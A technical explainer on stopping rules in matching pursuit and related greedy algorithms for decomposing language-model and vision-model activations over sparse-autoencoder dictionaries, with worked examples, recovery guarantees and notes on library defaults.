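# Stopping rules and per-token sparsity in pursuit-based decomposition of neural activations

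## How a pursuit algorithm decomposes one activation

Matching pursuit (MP) is a method for writing a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Engineers have used it on audio and other signals since the early 1990s, and researchers now use it to study the vectors that neural networks compute internally. The method adds one direction at a time and has no natural end, so the user must choose a stopping rule, which determines how many directions each vector gets.

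A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Many vision models do the same for patches of an image. Much interpretability research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents each property, or feature, as a direction, and an activation is roughly a sum of the few directions that apply to its token. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis as three conditions: there are far more directions than dimensions, any two directions are nearly orthogonal, and each activation uses only a small number of them.

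A dictionary is a set of candidate directions, called atoms, each scaled to length one. An atom may or may not match a feature of the network. Most dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations from a code with few non-zero entries. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function that sets most entries to zero. Its decoder multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds another bias. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the columns of the decoder matrix, suitably rescaled, as the atoms and the decoder bias as a centring term. There are other ways to build a dictionary. For example, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, store activations that the existing dictionary reconstructs badly, so each atom comes from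 a known prompt and token.

Given a dictionary, decomposing an activation x means finding coefficients z that

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ k.

Here the columns of D are the atoms, Dz is the reconstruction, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero coefficients, called the activation's L0. The atoms with non-zero coefficients form the support. Once the support is known, ordinary least squares gives the best coefficients, but choosing the support is hard. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 1,000 atoms on images of handwritten digits and allowed ten atoms per image, which gives about 2.6 × 10²³ possible choices of ten atoms. The problem is NP-hard in general, as Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) point out in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.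 Pursuit algorithms build a reasonable support greedily instead of searching for the best one.

### The matching pursuit loop

The residual r is the activation minus its current reconstruction. MP starts with r = x and every coefficient at zero, then repeats four operations:

1. Compute the inner product of the residual with every atom.
2. Pick the atom d whose inner product, c, is largest in absolute value.
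3. Add c to the coefficient of d.
4. Subtract c·d from the residual.

*Gradient Pursuits* (Blumensath and Davies, 2008) runs this loop "till stopping criterion is met" but does not specify the criterion, as is common in descriptions of MP.

The first operation takes nearly all the compute. Chanin (2025) notes in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* that one pass uses as much compute as the encoding step of an ordinary SAE, so a pursuit of 85 steps uses about as much compute as 85 encodings. Each inner product changes by c times the inner product between d and the atom concerned, so a table of inner products between atoms can replace the full computation. For a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, that table has about a billion entries, and Blumensath and Davies recommend using such a table mainly when most of its entries are zero.

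The subtraction in the fourth operation leaves a residual with no component along d, because d has length one. So the old residual is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides are the new residual and c·d. By Pythagoras,

‖r_new‖² = ‖r_old‖² − c².

The energy of a vector is its squared length. Each step lowers the residual's energy by the square of the coefficient found in that step. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) calls this the "energy conservation" equation. After T steps, the energy of x equals the sum of the T squared coefficients plus the energy of the last residual.

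So the error never rises. Costa and colleagues restate this for the MP-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose encoder runs MP on its own dictionary. They also restate an older theorem that the reconstruction converges to the projection of x onto the space the atoms span. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions normally spans the whole space, so the reconstruction converges to x itself, even if x is a noisy activation or pure noise. The error therefore has no low point partway through that would mark where to stop, and it doesn't show when the algorithm has finished fitting the features and begun to fit the remainder. Low error is also weak evidence that the atoms are right. On synthetic data with known features, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that MP-SAEs reconstructed best of the SAE types tested but matched the features poorly.

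The identity requires atoms of length exactly one, which trained dictionaries do not always have. The MP-SAE code in SAELens, a widely used library, starts with unit-length atoms but does not keep them at that length, and Chanin saw lengths drop below one in the sparser runs. After MP subtracts the contribution of an atom of length 0.9, the atom's inner product with the residual is still 19% of what it was, so MP may pick it again immediately. Rescaling the atoms restores the identity, but the resulting encoder differs slightly from the one that was trained.

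### Steps and distinct atoms

Even with unit-length atoms, the residual is only guaranteed to be orthogonal to d until the next step. A later subtraction can give it a component along d again, and MP may then select d again. This can happen with just two atoms in the plane. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with inner product 0.6, and let x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8).

| Step | Atom picked | c | Coefficient of d₁ | Coefficient of d₂ | Residual energy |
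|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 1 | d₁ | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | d₂ | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.230 |
| 3 | d₁ | −0.384 | 2.216 | 0.64 | 0.083 |
| 4 | d₂ | 0.230 | 2.216 | 0.870 | 0.030 |

The first step gives d₁ too large a coefficient, because it also counts the part of d₂ that points in the same direction. Later steps correct the excess, and the coefficients approach 2 and 1. Each step after the first leaves 36% of the residual energy (the square of 0.6), so MP never reaches those values exactly. Pati and colleagues use a similar two-atom example to argue that MP's error may still be large after any finite number of steps.

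Four steps have used two atoms. In general, T steps give an L0 of at most T, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* states. L0 is lower than T whenever MP selects an atom again, because the repeat uses a step without enlarging the support. *Blended Matching Pursuit* (2019) counts these repeats as a defect of the algorithm. The number of steps and L0 are easy to confuse in practice. Leask and colleagues, for example, set a limit on L0 and then run that many steps, so their figure is an upper bound on the number of distinct atoms.

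An MP implementation also has to handle atoms that are picked more than once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define an atom's coefficient as the sum of the values from every step that picked it. The MP pseudocode in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) overwrites the old value instead. In the example above, overwriting would leave d₁ with −0.384 after the third step, when the correct value is 2.216. Plain MP can also end with fewer atoms than steps, although the same post presents this as a difference between MP and gradient pursuit, which is described below.

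SAELens can also stop when the pursuit selects an atom again. In the two-atom example, this rule would end the pursuit at step three, when MP would otherwise correct its first coefficient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave the rule out of their benchmark and run a set number of steps because, they argue, early stopping complicates training and has not been shown to help.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit and gradient pursuit

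Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks atoms by the same test as MP and then refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares. On the two-atom example it picks d₁, then d₂, solves for the coefficients 2 and 1, and has no residual left. After each refit the residual is orthogonal to every chosen atom, so OMP never picks an atom twice and its steps and atoms always agree in number. (A refit can in principle set a coefficient to exactly zero, but this hardly ever happens with real data.)

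In OMP, the residual energy instead falls by c² divided by the squared length of the part of the new atom outside the span of the earlier ones. This squared length is at most one, so an OMP step removes at least as much energy as an MP step from the same residual. In the example, the second step has c = 0.64 and the part of d₂ outside the span of d₁ has squared length 0.64, so the energy falls by 0.64² / 0.64 = 0.64, which is all that was left. OMP finds the best coefficients for its support, but its greedy selection does not guarantee the best support.

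If the dictionary spans a space of m dimensions, OMP reaches zero error after at most m atoms. A decomposition with that many atoms is no longer sparse, so waiting for zero error is not a useful stopping rule. Each OMP step also takes more computation than an MP step, but which algorithm needs less overall depends on the signal. For one test signal, Pati and colleagues needed three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error with OMP as with MP. For another, which lay in the span of three atoms, OMP finished in three steps and MP took about 20 times as much computation.

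Blumensath and Davies designed gradient pursuit to approximate OMP with roughly the memory and computation of MP. It picks an atom as MP and OMP do, then moves the coefficients of all chosen atoms together. The direction is the gradient of the error, which is the list of inner products between the residual r and the chosen atoms, already computed when picking the atom. If v is the sum of the chosen atoms weighted by these inner products, the best step size is ⟨r, v⟩ / ‖v‖². A single move does not usually reach the least-squares solution, so the residual still overlaps with earlier atoms and the algorithm may pick one of them again. Blumensath and Davies allow this deliberately, because a large inner product with an atom already chosen means that the coefficients are still far from their least-squares values, and a repeat pick gives them another move. Google DeepMind chose gradient pursuit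 to replace an SAE's encoder because it needs only matrix multiplications, which suit the chips that run language models better than OMP's matrix factorisations do.

Two adjustments are common when the atoms come from an SAE. Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, and a pursuit can match this by picking the largest inner product without taking absolute values. The MP-SAE picks this way, while Leask and colleagues keep the absolute value. Without it, MP cannot lower a coefficient that it has set too high. After two steps of the example, the residual has inner products of −0.384 with d₁ and zero with d₂. No atom has a positive inner product left, so non-negative MP cannot lower d₁'s coefficient of 2.6. In a larger dictionary it would probably pick a third atom that x does not contain. Google DeepMind's version of gradient pursuit also picks without absolute values, but its gradient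 move can lower old coefficients. It then resets any negative coefficients to zero. The move is guaranteed to reduce the error, but the reset is not.

The other adjustment is to the bias, which Costa and colleagues subtract before the pursuit starts, so that the first residual is x − b, and add back to the reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use no bias and start from x. If the activations share a large common component, a pursuit without a bias has to use atoms to represent that component for every token. The starting energy also differs, so a rule that stops at a given percentage of it sets a different energy threshold in each method.

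### Three example activations

The chapters on individual rules use the same three activations. To keep the arithmetic simple, their atoms are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is orthogonal to the others. Activation A has coefficients 8, 4, 2, 1, 1. Activation B has coefficients 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3. Activation C is A multiplied by ten, so its coefficients are 80, 40, 20, 10, 10.

When the atoms are orthonormal, subtracting one atom's component from the residual doesn't change the residual's inner products with the other atoms. MP therefore picks atoms in decreasing order of coefficient magnitude, never picks the same atom twice, and finds the best support for every number of atoms. OMP and gradient pursuit give the same result. After each step, the residual energy equals the activation's total energy minus the sum of the squared coefficients so far.

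| Steps taken | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 75 | 8,600 |
| 1 | 22 | 59 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 6 | 43 | 600 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 200 |
| 4 | 1 | 18 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | – | 0 | – |

A and B start with similar energy, but the first atom removes 74% of A's and only 21% of B's. Each step removes the same proportion of energy from C as from A, and the two differ only in scale.

Real dictionaries have more atoms than the space has dimensions, so their atoms cannot all be orthogonal. The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso puts 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions, and the absolute inner product between a direction and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. With this much overlap, the residual energy shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero as it does in the table, and the stopping rule determines how many more atoms to add as it shrinks.

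There are four main kinds of stopping rule. A fixed count ends every pursuit after the same number of steps or atoms. A residual threshold ends it once the remaining energy falls below a set amount, or a set share of either the starting energy or the variance of the activations. A gain rule ends it when the next atom would reduce the residual energy by too little. A shared budget fixes the total number of atoms for a group of tokens but lets the number vary between tokens.

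## Stopping after a fixed number of atoms

The simplest stopping rule runs the same number of steps, k, for every token. OMP then gives each token exactly k atoms, while MP gives at most k because it can select the same atom more than once.

Stopping after a fixed number of atoms lets the user know the compute per token before seeing any data, because each step takes one pass over the dictionary. It also means that all the tokens in a batch on a graphics processor finish together. If the count can vary, a simple implementation keeps running until the slowest token is done. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin warns that training an MP-SAE with neither a step limit nor a suitable error threshold can easily take over 100 hours on an Nvidia H100, compared with about two hours for a comparable ordinary SAE. An MP-SAE with a fixed 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as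 one that stopped based on the size of the residual, and reconstructed slightly better.

A fixed count also makes methods easier to compare. More atoms nearly always mean lower error, so a difference in reconstruction is informative only at equal L0. Equal L0 is hard to arrange with some SAEs, such as the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate activation threshold for each atom and doesn't let the user set L0 directly. Leask and colleagues point out that an earlier evaluation picked the JumpReLU SAEs closest to a target L0 and ended up comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity.

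Changing k afterwards also takes little compute, because a greedy pursuit of 100 steps produces the results for 1 to 99 steps along the way. *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that an MP-SAE can run a different number of steps at inference than in training, and that each extra step still improves the approximation, a guarantee other SAE types lack.

### When k steps find the right atoms

There is also a theoretical argument for a fixed count. Suppose an activation is exactly a sum of K atoms, with no noise. Let μ be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. OMP run for K steps finds exactly those K atoms if

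μ < 1/(2K − 1), or equivalently K < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

*A Simple Proof of the Mutual Incoherence Condition for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2011) proves this by induction on the steps. The guarantee is deterministic and applies to any dictionary with unit-length atoms, as Davenport and Wakin (2009) point out in *Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit using the Restricted Isometry Property*.

The condition comes from comparing two inner products. Let M be the absolute value of the largest coefficient. The atom with that coefficient has an inner product with x of at least M − (K − 1)μM in absolute value, because each of the other K − 1 atoms can cancel at most μM of it. An atom outside the support has an inner product with x of at most KμM in absolute value. The first bound is larger than the second whenever (2K − 1)μ < 1, so the first atom OMP picks is in the support. After the refit, the residual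 is still a combination of the same K atoms, so the same comparison applies at the next step. OMP never picks an atom twice, so after K steps it has found all of them.

For the dictionaries used on activations, this guarantee is very weak. In the synthetic benchmark mentioned earlier, closest neighbours overlap by about 0.15 on average, so the coherence is at least 0.15. That gives K < 3.83, a guarantee for at most three atoms. Published decompositions of activations use tens or hundreds of atoms. The Welch bound, a lower limit on coherence, is about 0.035 for a dictionary of the benchmark's size (16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions). Even a dictionary that reached this limit would have a guarantee for only 14 atoms.

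But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. It has to cover the worst combination of atoms and coefficients, and most activations are easier than that. For example, the atoms d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529) have a coherence of 0.6, so the condition guarantees recovery of only one atom.

- If x = d₁ + d₂, the inner products are 1, 1 and 1.2. OMP picks d₃ first, which is wrong. After two steps, the true count, it has still missed one of the two atoms and leaves 22% of the energy. A third step would find the missing atom, and the refit would then set the coefficient of d₃ to zero.
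- If x = 3d₁ + d₂, the inner products are 3, 1 and 2.4. OMP picks d₁, then d₂, and recovers x exactly.

Unequal coefficients help because the largest atom stands out and OMP removes it before looking for the next. Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014), in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*, show that the condition relaxes towards μ < 1/K as the coefficients decay more steeply. At a coherence of 0.15, that bound allows six atoms instead of three. They also prove that, without noise, no guarantee based on coherence alone can be better.

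Guarantees for larger K must allow OMP to fail on some supports. Chi and Calderbank (2012), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, prove that OMP succeeds with high probability for K that grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the worst-case guarantee grows only with its square root. Their theorem requires a coherence below 1/(240 log p), where p is the number of atoms. For 16,384 atoms that limit is about 0.0004, far below the lowest coherence possible in 768 dimensions. So the theorem explains why OMP can do much better than the worst case, but it doesn't guarantee recovery at any particular k for a real dictionary.

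Exact recovery also requires low noise. For activations, noise means whatever part of the vector is not a sum of the K atoms. Wang (2015), in *Support Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit in the Presence of Noise*, calls K steps "arguably the most natural stopping rule" for finding an exact support, since K steps select K atoms. Wang proves that OMP can recover every K-atom support only if the signal has more than K times the energy of the noise, so with 32 atoms the noise must have less than about 3% of the signal's energy. At a fixed noise level, OMP can still find most of the support, but Wang's bound on the share of errors grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest coefficients.

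All of this assumes that the user knows K, but Wang acknowledges that K is often unavailable and that real signals may be only approximately sparse. Chi and Calderbank analyse two versions of OMP, one that stops after a known K atoms and one that stops when no atom has a large enough inner product with the residual. They find almost identical guarantees for both, though the second needs the noise level instead of K. In theory, then, a fixed count is no more accurate than a well-set threshold.

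### When the number of active features varies

If the number of active features K varies between tokens, a fixed number of atoms k cannot match it on every token. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, tested this on synthetic data with 1,024 feature directions in 128 dimensions and between 1 and 49 active features per sample. Vompa trained MP-SAEs with 1 to 32 steps and scored the supports by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of chosen atoms that are correct) and recall (the share of active features found). If each step finds a new, correct feature, the ideal number of steps equals the number of active features, but choosing it requires knowing how many features are active.

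A mismatch between the number of atoms picked and the number of active features limits F1 even if the pursuit makes no avoidable mistake. If a pursuit picks n different atoms and K features are active, F1 is at most 2·min(n, K)/(n + K). With 32 atoms, this maximum is 1 when 32 features are active, 0.79 when 49 are active and 0.40 when 8 are active.

Vompa's alternative, the IHT-SAE, starts from the k largest outputs of an ordinary encoder, then repeatedly corrects all the coefficients using the residual, keeping at most k each time. It can run more corrections without adding atoms, but the user still has to choose k.

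The three example activations show the same problem in terms of energy. With k = 3:

| Activation | Energy at the start | Energy left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 2 | 2.3% |
| B | 75 | 27 | 36% |
| C | 8,600 | 200 | 2.3% |

A fixed count ignores scale, so it treats A and C the same. B has six coefficients of similar size and loses half of them. Each of its missing atoms has a coefficient of 3, while A's third atom has a coefficient of only 2. Pooling A and B would give a mean L0 of 3 and 18% of the energy unexplained, which describes neither activation.

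A fixed count therefore gives too few atoms to crowded activations like B and too many to simple ones, where the pursuit keeps adding atoms after it has found all those actually present. In the orthonormal example, A has no residual left after five steps. A real activation almost always has some, and with thousands of atoms available, one of them will overlap with it by chance. If that overlap is around 0.15, the step removes about 2% of the remaining energy. The error goes down, but the support gains an atom that may have nothing to do with the token.

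An example from Leask and colleagues may show this happening. They used an L0 of 40 to decompose a token from a patent on a camera system, and listed the source text of each atom. The atom with the largest coefficient, 4.2, came from a passage about electronic imaging. Atoms further down the list came from a passage about the motions of the Moon (0.64) and one that mentions the clothing shop H&M (0.69). These could be leftovers, but Leask and colleagues caution that an atom's source text can mislead and that small coefficients are hard to interpret.

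Setting the count too high during training can also affect the dictionary. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest encoder outputs for each activation, on a toy network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. With k = 4, the SAEs learned a close match for all 22 features in every training run. As L0 rose, the share of features matched fell. These SAEs do not use pursuit, but the result is a reason not to raise k in training just to lower the error.

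Vompa compared encoders on real networks with k fixed at 32. For CLIP, an image model, the MP-SAE reached an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.76 and the TopK SAE 0.70. For the language model Qwen3-4B, both reached about 0.999, but replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its loss by 0.04 with the MP-SAE and by 0.10 with the TopK SAE. An IHT-SAE using as much compute as the MP-SAE raised the loss by 0.13. Vompa attributes MP's advantage on the language model to steeply decaying coefficients, as in the 3d₁ + d₂ example.

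This comparison shows which encoder makes better use of up to 32 atoms, but not that 32 is the right number for any token. On CLIP, the MP-SAE left about 24% of the variance unexplained. If all of that counted as noise, the signal would have only about three times the energy of the noise, but Wang's condition for 32 atoms requires more than 32 times.

### Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations

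ITDA, the method of Leask and colleagues, combines a fixed count with an error threshold. The fixed count applies when ITDA decomposes an activation, and the threshold decides whether that activation should become a new atom. Building the dictionary works as follows:

1. Start with a small dictionary, for example of common activations.
2. Decompose each training activation with a fixed number of pursuit steps.
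3. If the squared error exceeds a threshold τ, scale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary.
4. Remove duplicates, which can arise because the method processes activations in batches.

The method description uses MP, but the pseudocode for building the dictionary calls OMP. A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and lower error.

The threshold τ partly compensates for the fixed count. If the error after k steps exceeds τ, ITDA adds the activation itself to the dictionary as an atom, and one step can then reconstruct it exactly. With k = 3 and τ = 10, B would join the dictionary (error 27) and A would not (error 2). C would also join (error 200), although it has the same proportions as A, because τ is an absolute amount. The new atom for B would be a mixture of six directions, so a low L0 in ITDA does not necessarily mean that few features are present.

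ITDA's main advantage is that it takes little data and compute to train. Leask and colleagues reached its best performance with about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison had used hundreds of millions. Building a dictionary for GPT-2 small took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. They also built dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a consumer graphics card. The dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion-parameter model had 17,939 atoms, and the published decompositions from that layer use an L0 of 40.

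Leask and colleagues measured reconstruction quality by loss recovered. Deleting an activation increases the model's loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that the reconstruction undoes. On two small Pythia language models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs, the original type, which set negative encoder outputs to zero and penalise large ones, but it did worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. They made no such comparison for the Llama models and gave only a few hand-picked examples of interpretable atoms.

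These results don't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because ITDA and the SAEs also use different dictionaries. They were also hard to match, because ReLU SAEs have no fixed L0 and ITDA has no fixed dictionary size. Leask and colleagues therefore cropped the ITDA dictionaries to a set size. The comparison with TopK SAEs is the cleanest, since both methods let the user set L0.

### Choosing k and checking the defaults

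For a comparison with an existing SAE, the number of distinct atoms should match that SAE's mean L0. Otherwise, the choice of k depends on whether missed features or false ones matter more. A small k misses features but adds fewer false ones. Chi and Calderbank prove, under strict conditions, that if only the few largest coefficients stand out clearly from the noise, the first few atoms picked still belong to the true support, though they may not be the ones with the largest coefficients. A small k is therefore better for trusting each selected atom, but reconstructing most of the activation requires a larger k.

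Any important result is worth repeating at half and double the chosen k. One run at the largest value gives all three decompositions if the program saves the coefficients at each step. This tests only how k affects the decomposition, and testing its effect on a learned dictionary requires training the dictionary again.

Software defaults are a poor guide, and some do not give a fixed count at all:

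- **SAELens.** According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the step limit for an MP-SAE defaults to the dimension of the activation, so a 1,024-dimensional activation can get up to 1,024 steps. For a fixed count, the guide recommends an error threshold of zero, a step limit of k, and leaving on the option that stops at a repeated atom. Chanin turns that option off, which is the right setting for exactly k steps. SAELens' TopK SAEs default to k = 100.
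- **Overcomplete.** The Kempner Institute's *Matching Pursuit SAE (MpSAE)* describes this library's version, which always runs k steps and has no error threshold. The default is k = 1, so a user who forgets to set it gets one atom per activation.
- **scikit-learn.** The documentation page scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.OrthogonalMatchingPursuit* gives a default of 10% of "n_features", which here means the number of atoms. For 16,384 atoms that is 1,638, more than twice the 768 dimensions of the earlier example. OMP would reconstruct the activation completely before reaching the limit, and the code in scikit-learn's *_omp.py* would then stop with a warning. Setting an error tolerance overrides the count, so a user who sets both gets no limit of k atoms.

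## Stopping when the residual is small enough

With a residual threshold, the pursuit adds atoms until the reconstruction is close enough, so a crowded activation like B gets more atoms than a simple one like A. The threshold is usually combined with a limit on the number of steps. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, stops MP after k steps or once the residual's length is at most ε.

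There are two common ways to define "close enough". An absolute threshold applies the same limit τ to every token:

‖r‖² ≤ τ.

A relative threshold requires the reconstruction to explain a share p of the activation's own energy:

‖r‖² ≤ (1 − p)‖x‖².

Some programs test the residual's length instead of its energy, which is the length squared. A limit of 50 on length is equivalent to a limit of 2,500 on energy, and a residual with 10% of the original energy still has about 32% of the original length.

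The three example activations give different counts under the two rules:

| Activation | Atoms for 90% of energy | Energy left | Atoms for residual energy of at most 10 | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 600 | 5 | 0 |

Multiplying A by ten to get C also multiplies every inner product by ten, so MP and OMP pick the same atoms in the same order. The relative limit grows with the activation, so the pursuit stops at the same step. The absolute limit doesn't change, so running C with a limit of 10 is the same as running A with a limit of 0.1. *The Little Engine that Could* (2016), a paper on image restoration, notes that rescaling an input can change the number of atoms OMP picks, but calls this extremely rare. This is true for the tiny changes in scale the paper considers, but not for a tenfold change.

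Neither rule is right in general. The relative rule drops coefficients of 20 and 10 from C but keeps coefficients of 3 in B, which is odd if a coefficient's size means the same thing in every token. But many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. Then only the proportions matter, and A and C should have the same number of coefficients.

Rescaling all activations to the same length first turns an absolute threshold into a relative one. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses this rescaling with an ordinary SAE, scaling each token's activation to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and undoing the scaling after decoding. Every rescaled activation has energy (squared length) d. With 768 dimensions, stopping when the residual's energy falls to 76.8 is the same as requiring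 the decomposition to capture 90% of the activation's energy.

### How centring changes a relative threshold

Whether the user first subtracts the activations' common component, roughly their mean, makes a big difference to a relative threshold.

Suppose every token contains the same component m, which has length 30 and therefore energy 900. Suppose also that m is orthogonal to A's atoms and that the dictionary has an atom for it. The activation m + A has an energy of 986, so a 90% requirement allows a residual energy of 98.6. The first step removes m and leaves 86, so the pursuit stops before it finds any of A's atoms. The same happens to m + B, so both tokens get an L0 of 1 and L0 no longer distinguishes them.

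After centring, the requirement applies to A alone, the limit is 8.6, and the pursuit finds two atoms. Without centring, the user would have to require 99.1% of the energy to get the same result. Centring matters much less with an absolute threshold. With a limit of 10, the pursuit needs three atoms without centring (one for m and two for A) and two after centring.

Dividing the error by the variance instead of the energy already includes the centring, because variance measures distance from the mean. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) centres the activations without dividing them by their standard deviation, so the raw error depends on their scale, and it reports an explained variance of 0.9978 instead. For a stopping rule, the user must also choose whether the limit is a share of each token's own squared distance from the mean or of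 the average over the dataset. The first option makes the rule relative. The second gives every token the same limit, so the rule is an absolute threshold in different units.

Centring also creates some very short vectors, because some activations lie close to the mean. A relative threshold can be too strict for these. Suppose each activation includes energy of about 5 that no small set of atoms explains. For A, the 90% rule allows a residual energy of 8.6, so the pursuit can stop without fitting any of that 5. For a token with a total energy of 40, the rule allows only 4, so the pursuit has to fit part of it before stopping.

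### Tokens with very large norms

In many language models, a few tokens have activations with far larger norms than the rest because a handful of coordinates take very large values. These values, called massive activations, cause problems for both rules.

Under an absolute threshold, a token with a very large norm can use a huge number of atoms. If its norm is 100 times that of a typical token, the pursuit must reduce the residual to a fraction of the token's energy that is 10,000 times smaller than for the typical token. In practice, the pursuit runs until it reaches the step limit.

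A relative threshold has the opposite problem. Suppose an activation consists of A plus one component of length 100, for a total energy of 10,086. After one atom captures the large component, the residual energy is 86, less than 1% of the total. Even a rule that requires explaining 99% of the energy would stop the pursuit there, before it selects any of A's atoms.

A small residual on such tokens is also weak evidence that the atoms are right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along one direction v and differ only in size. It proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs with two or more active atoms reconstruct these activations perfectly, and that the atoms of one such SAE can be almost orthogonal to those of another. The proof uses pairs of atoms that deviate from v in opposite directions, so that their components orthogonal to v cancel.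 It is safer to exclude these tokens when choosing a threshold and to report them separately.

### Setting the threshold from known noise

In signal processing, the absolute threshold usually comes from the noise level. Suppose x = Dz + e, where e is noise with n independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation σ. Once the pursuit has found all the atoms in Dz, only noise is left, so it should stop when the residual is no longer than the noise is likely to be. The usual formula for that length comes from four steps:

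1. ‖e‖²/σ² is a sum of n squared standard normal variables. It has mean n and standard deviation √(2n).
2. For large n, this sum is roughly normal. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than s standard deviations with probability at most exp(−s²/2).
3. Setting that probability to 1/n gives s = √(2 log n).
4. The value s standard deviations above the mean is n + √(2 log n)·√(2n), which equals n + 2√(n log n).

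The rule is therefore to stop when

‖r‖ ≤ σ√(n + 2√(n log n)).

The second step uses a normal approximation, but the result holds exactly. Cai and Wang (2011) state in a lemma of *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Signal Recovery With Noise* that the length of Gaussian noise is at most this threshold with probability at least 1 − 1/n. With 768 dimensions, the threshold is 30.2σ and the typical length of the noise is 27.7σ.

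Cai and Wang also prove when this rule finds exactly the right atoms. Let b be the threshold on length, K the true number of atoms and μ the coherence. OMP recovers the support if the noise is no longer than b, μ < 1/(2K − 1), and every true coefficient is at least

2b / (1 − (2K − 1)μ)

in absolute value. The condition on μ is the same as for a fixed count without noise. The condition on the coefficients keeps the residual longer than b while any true atom is still missing. When none is missing, the residual is the part of the noise orthogonal to the chosen atoms, which is no longer than b, and OMP stops.

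This condition is demanding even with orthonormal atoms, where each coefficient must be at least twice the length of the whole noise vector. With a coherence of 0.15 and three atoms, each coefficient must be at least 8b. If some coefficients are smaller, OMP still picks only correct atoms until it has found all the large ones, but it may then add wrong ones before it stops. Cai and Wang show that a higher stopping threshold prevents this. In the same three-atom example, their threshold is 19b, and the guarantee covers only coefficients above about 29b.

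Shen and Li (2018), in *Sparse Signals Recovery from Noisy Measurements by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, prove a similar result for the same threshold under the restricted isometry property. This property limits how much the length of any combination of a few atoms can differ from the length of its coefficient vector, and is weaker than requiring low coherence. Even so, a dictionary with a coherence of 0.15 can't meet their condition for combinations of more than 13 atoms.

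### Image denoising

The rule works well in image denoising. In *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*, Elad and Aharon (2006) added Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ to photographs and cut them into overlapping 8 × 8-pixel patches. For each patch, OMP added atoms from a 256-atom dictionary until the root-mean-square error per pixel fell below 1.15σ. They then averaged the overlapping reconstructions. The results matched or beat the leading methods of the time at moderate noise levels. Patches used an average of 2.96 atoms at one noise level and 1.12 at a higher one, because more noise raises the threshold and OMP stops earlier.

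Elad and Aharon chose C by experiment. Lebrun and Leclaire (2012), in *An Implementation and Detailed Analysis of the K-SVD Image Denoising Algorithm*, instead set C so that the noise falls below the threshold with probability 0.93. They explain that the noisy patch probably lies within distance Cσ√n of the clean one. If the clean patch is the only one within that distance that a few atoms can represent, a search for a sparse reconstruction should find it.

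A probability of 0.93 gives a C of about 1.13 for a patch of 64 pixels and about 1.04 for 768 dimensions. C is smaller in higher dimensions because the length of Gaussian noise varies less relative to its average. An accurate σ therefore matters more there. If the user underestimates σ by 5%, the chance that the noise falls below the threshold drops from 93% to about 80% for the patch, but to about 29% in 768 dimensions. When the noise is above the threshold, the pursuit starts fitting it.

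The method also requires knowing the noise level σ. Elad and Aharon ran only one round of denoising because that round changes the image, leaving its noise level unknown. *Deep K-SVD Denoising* (2019) describes the same difficulty.

### What counts as noise in an activation

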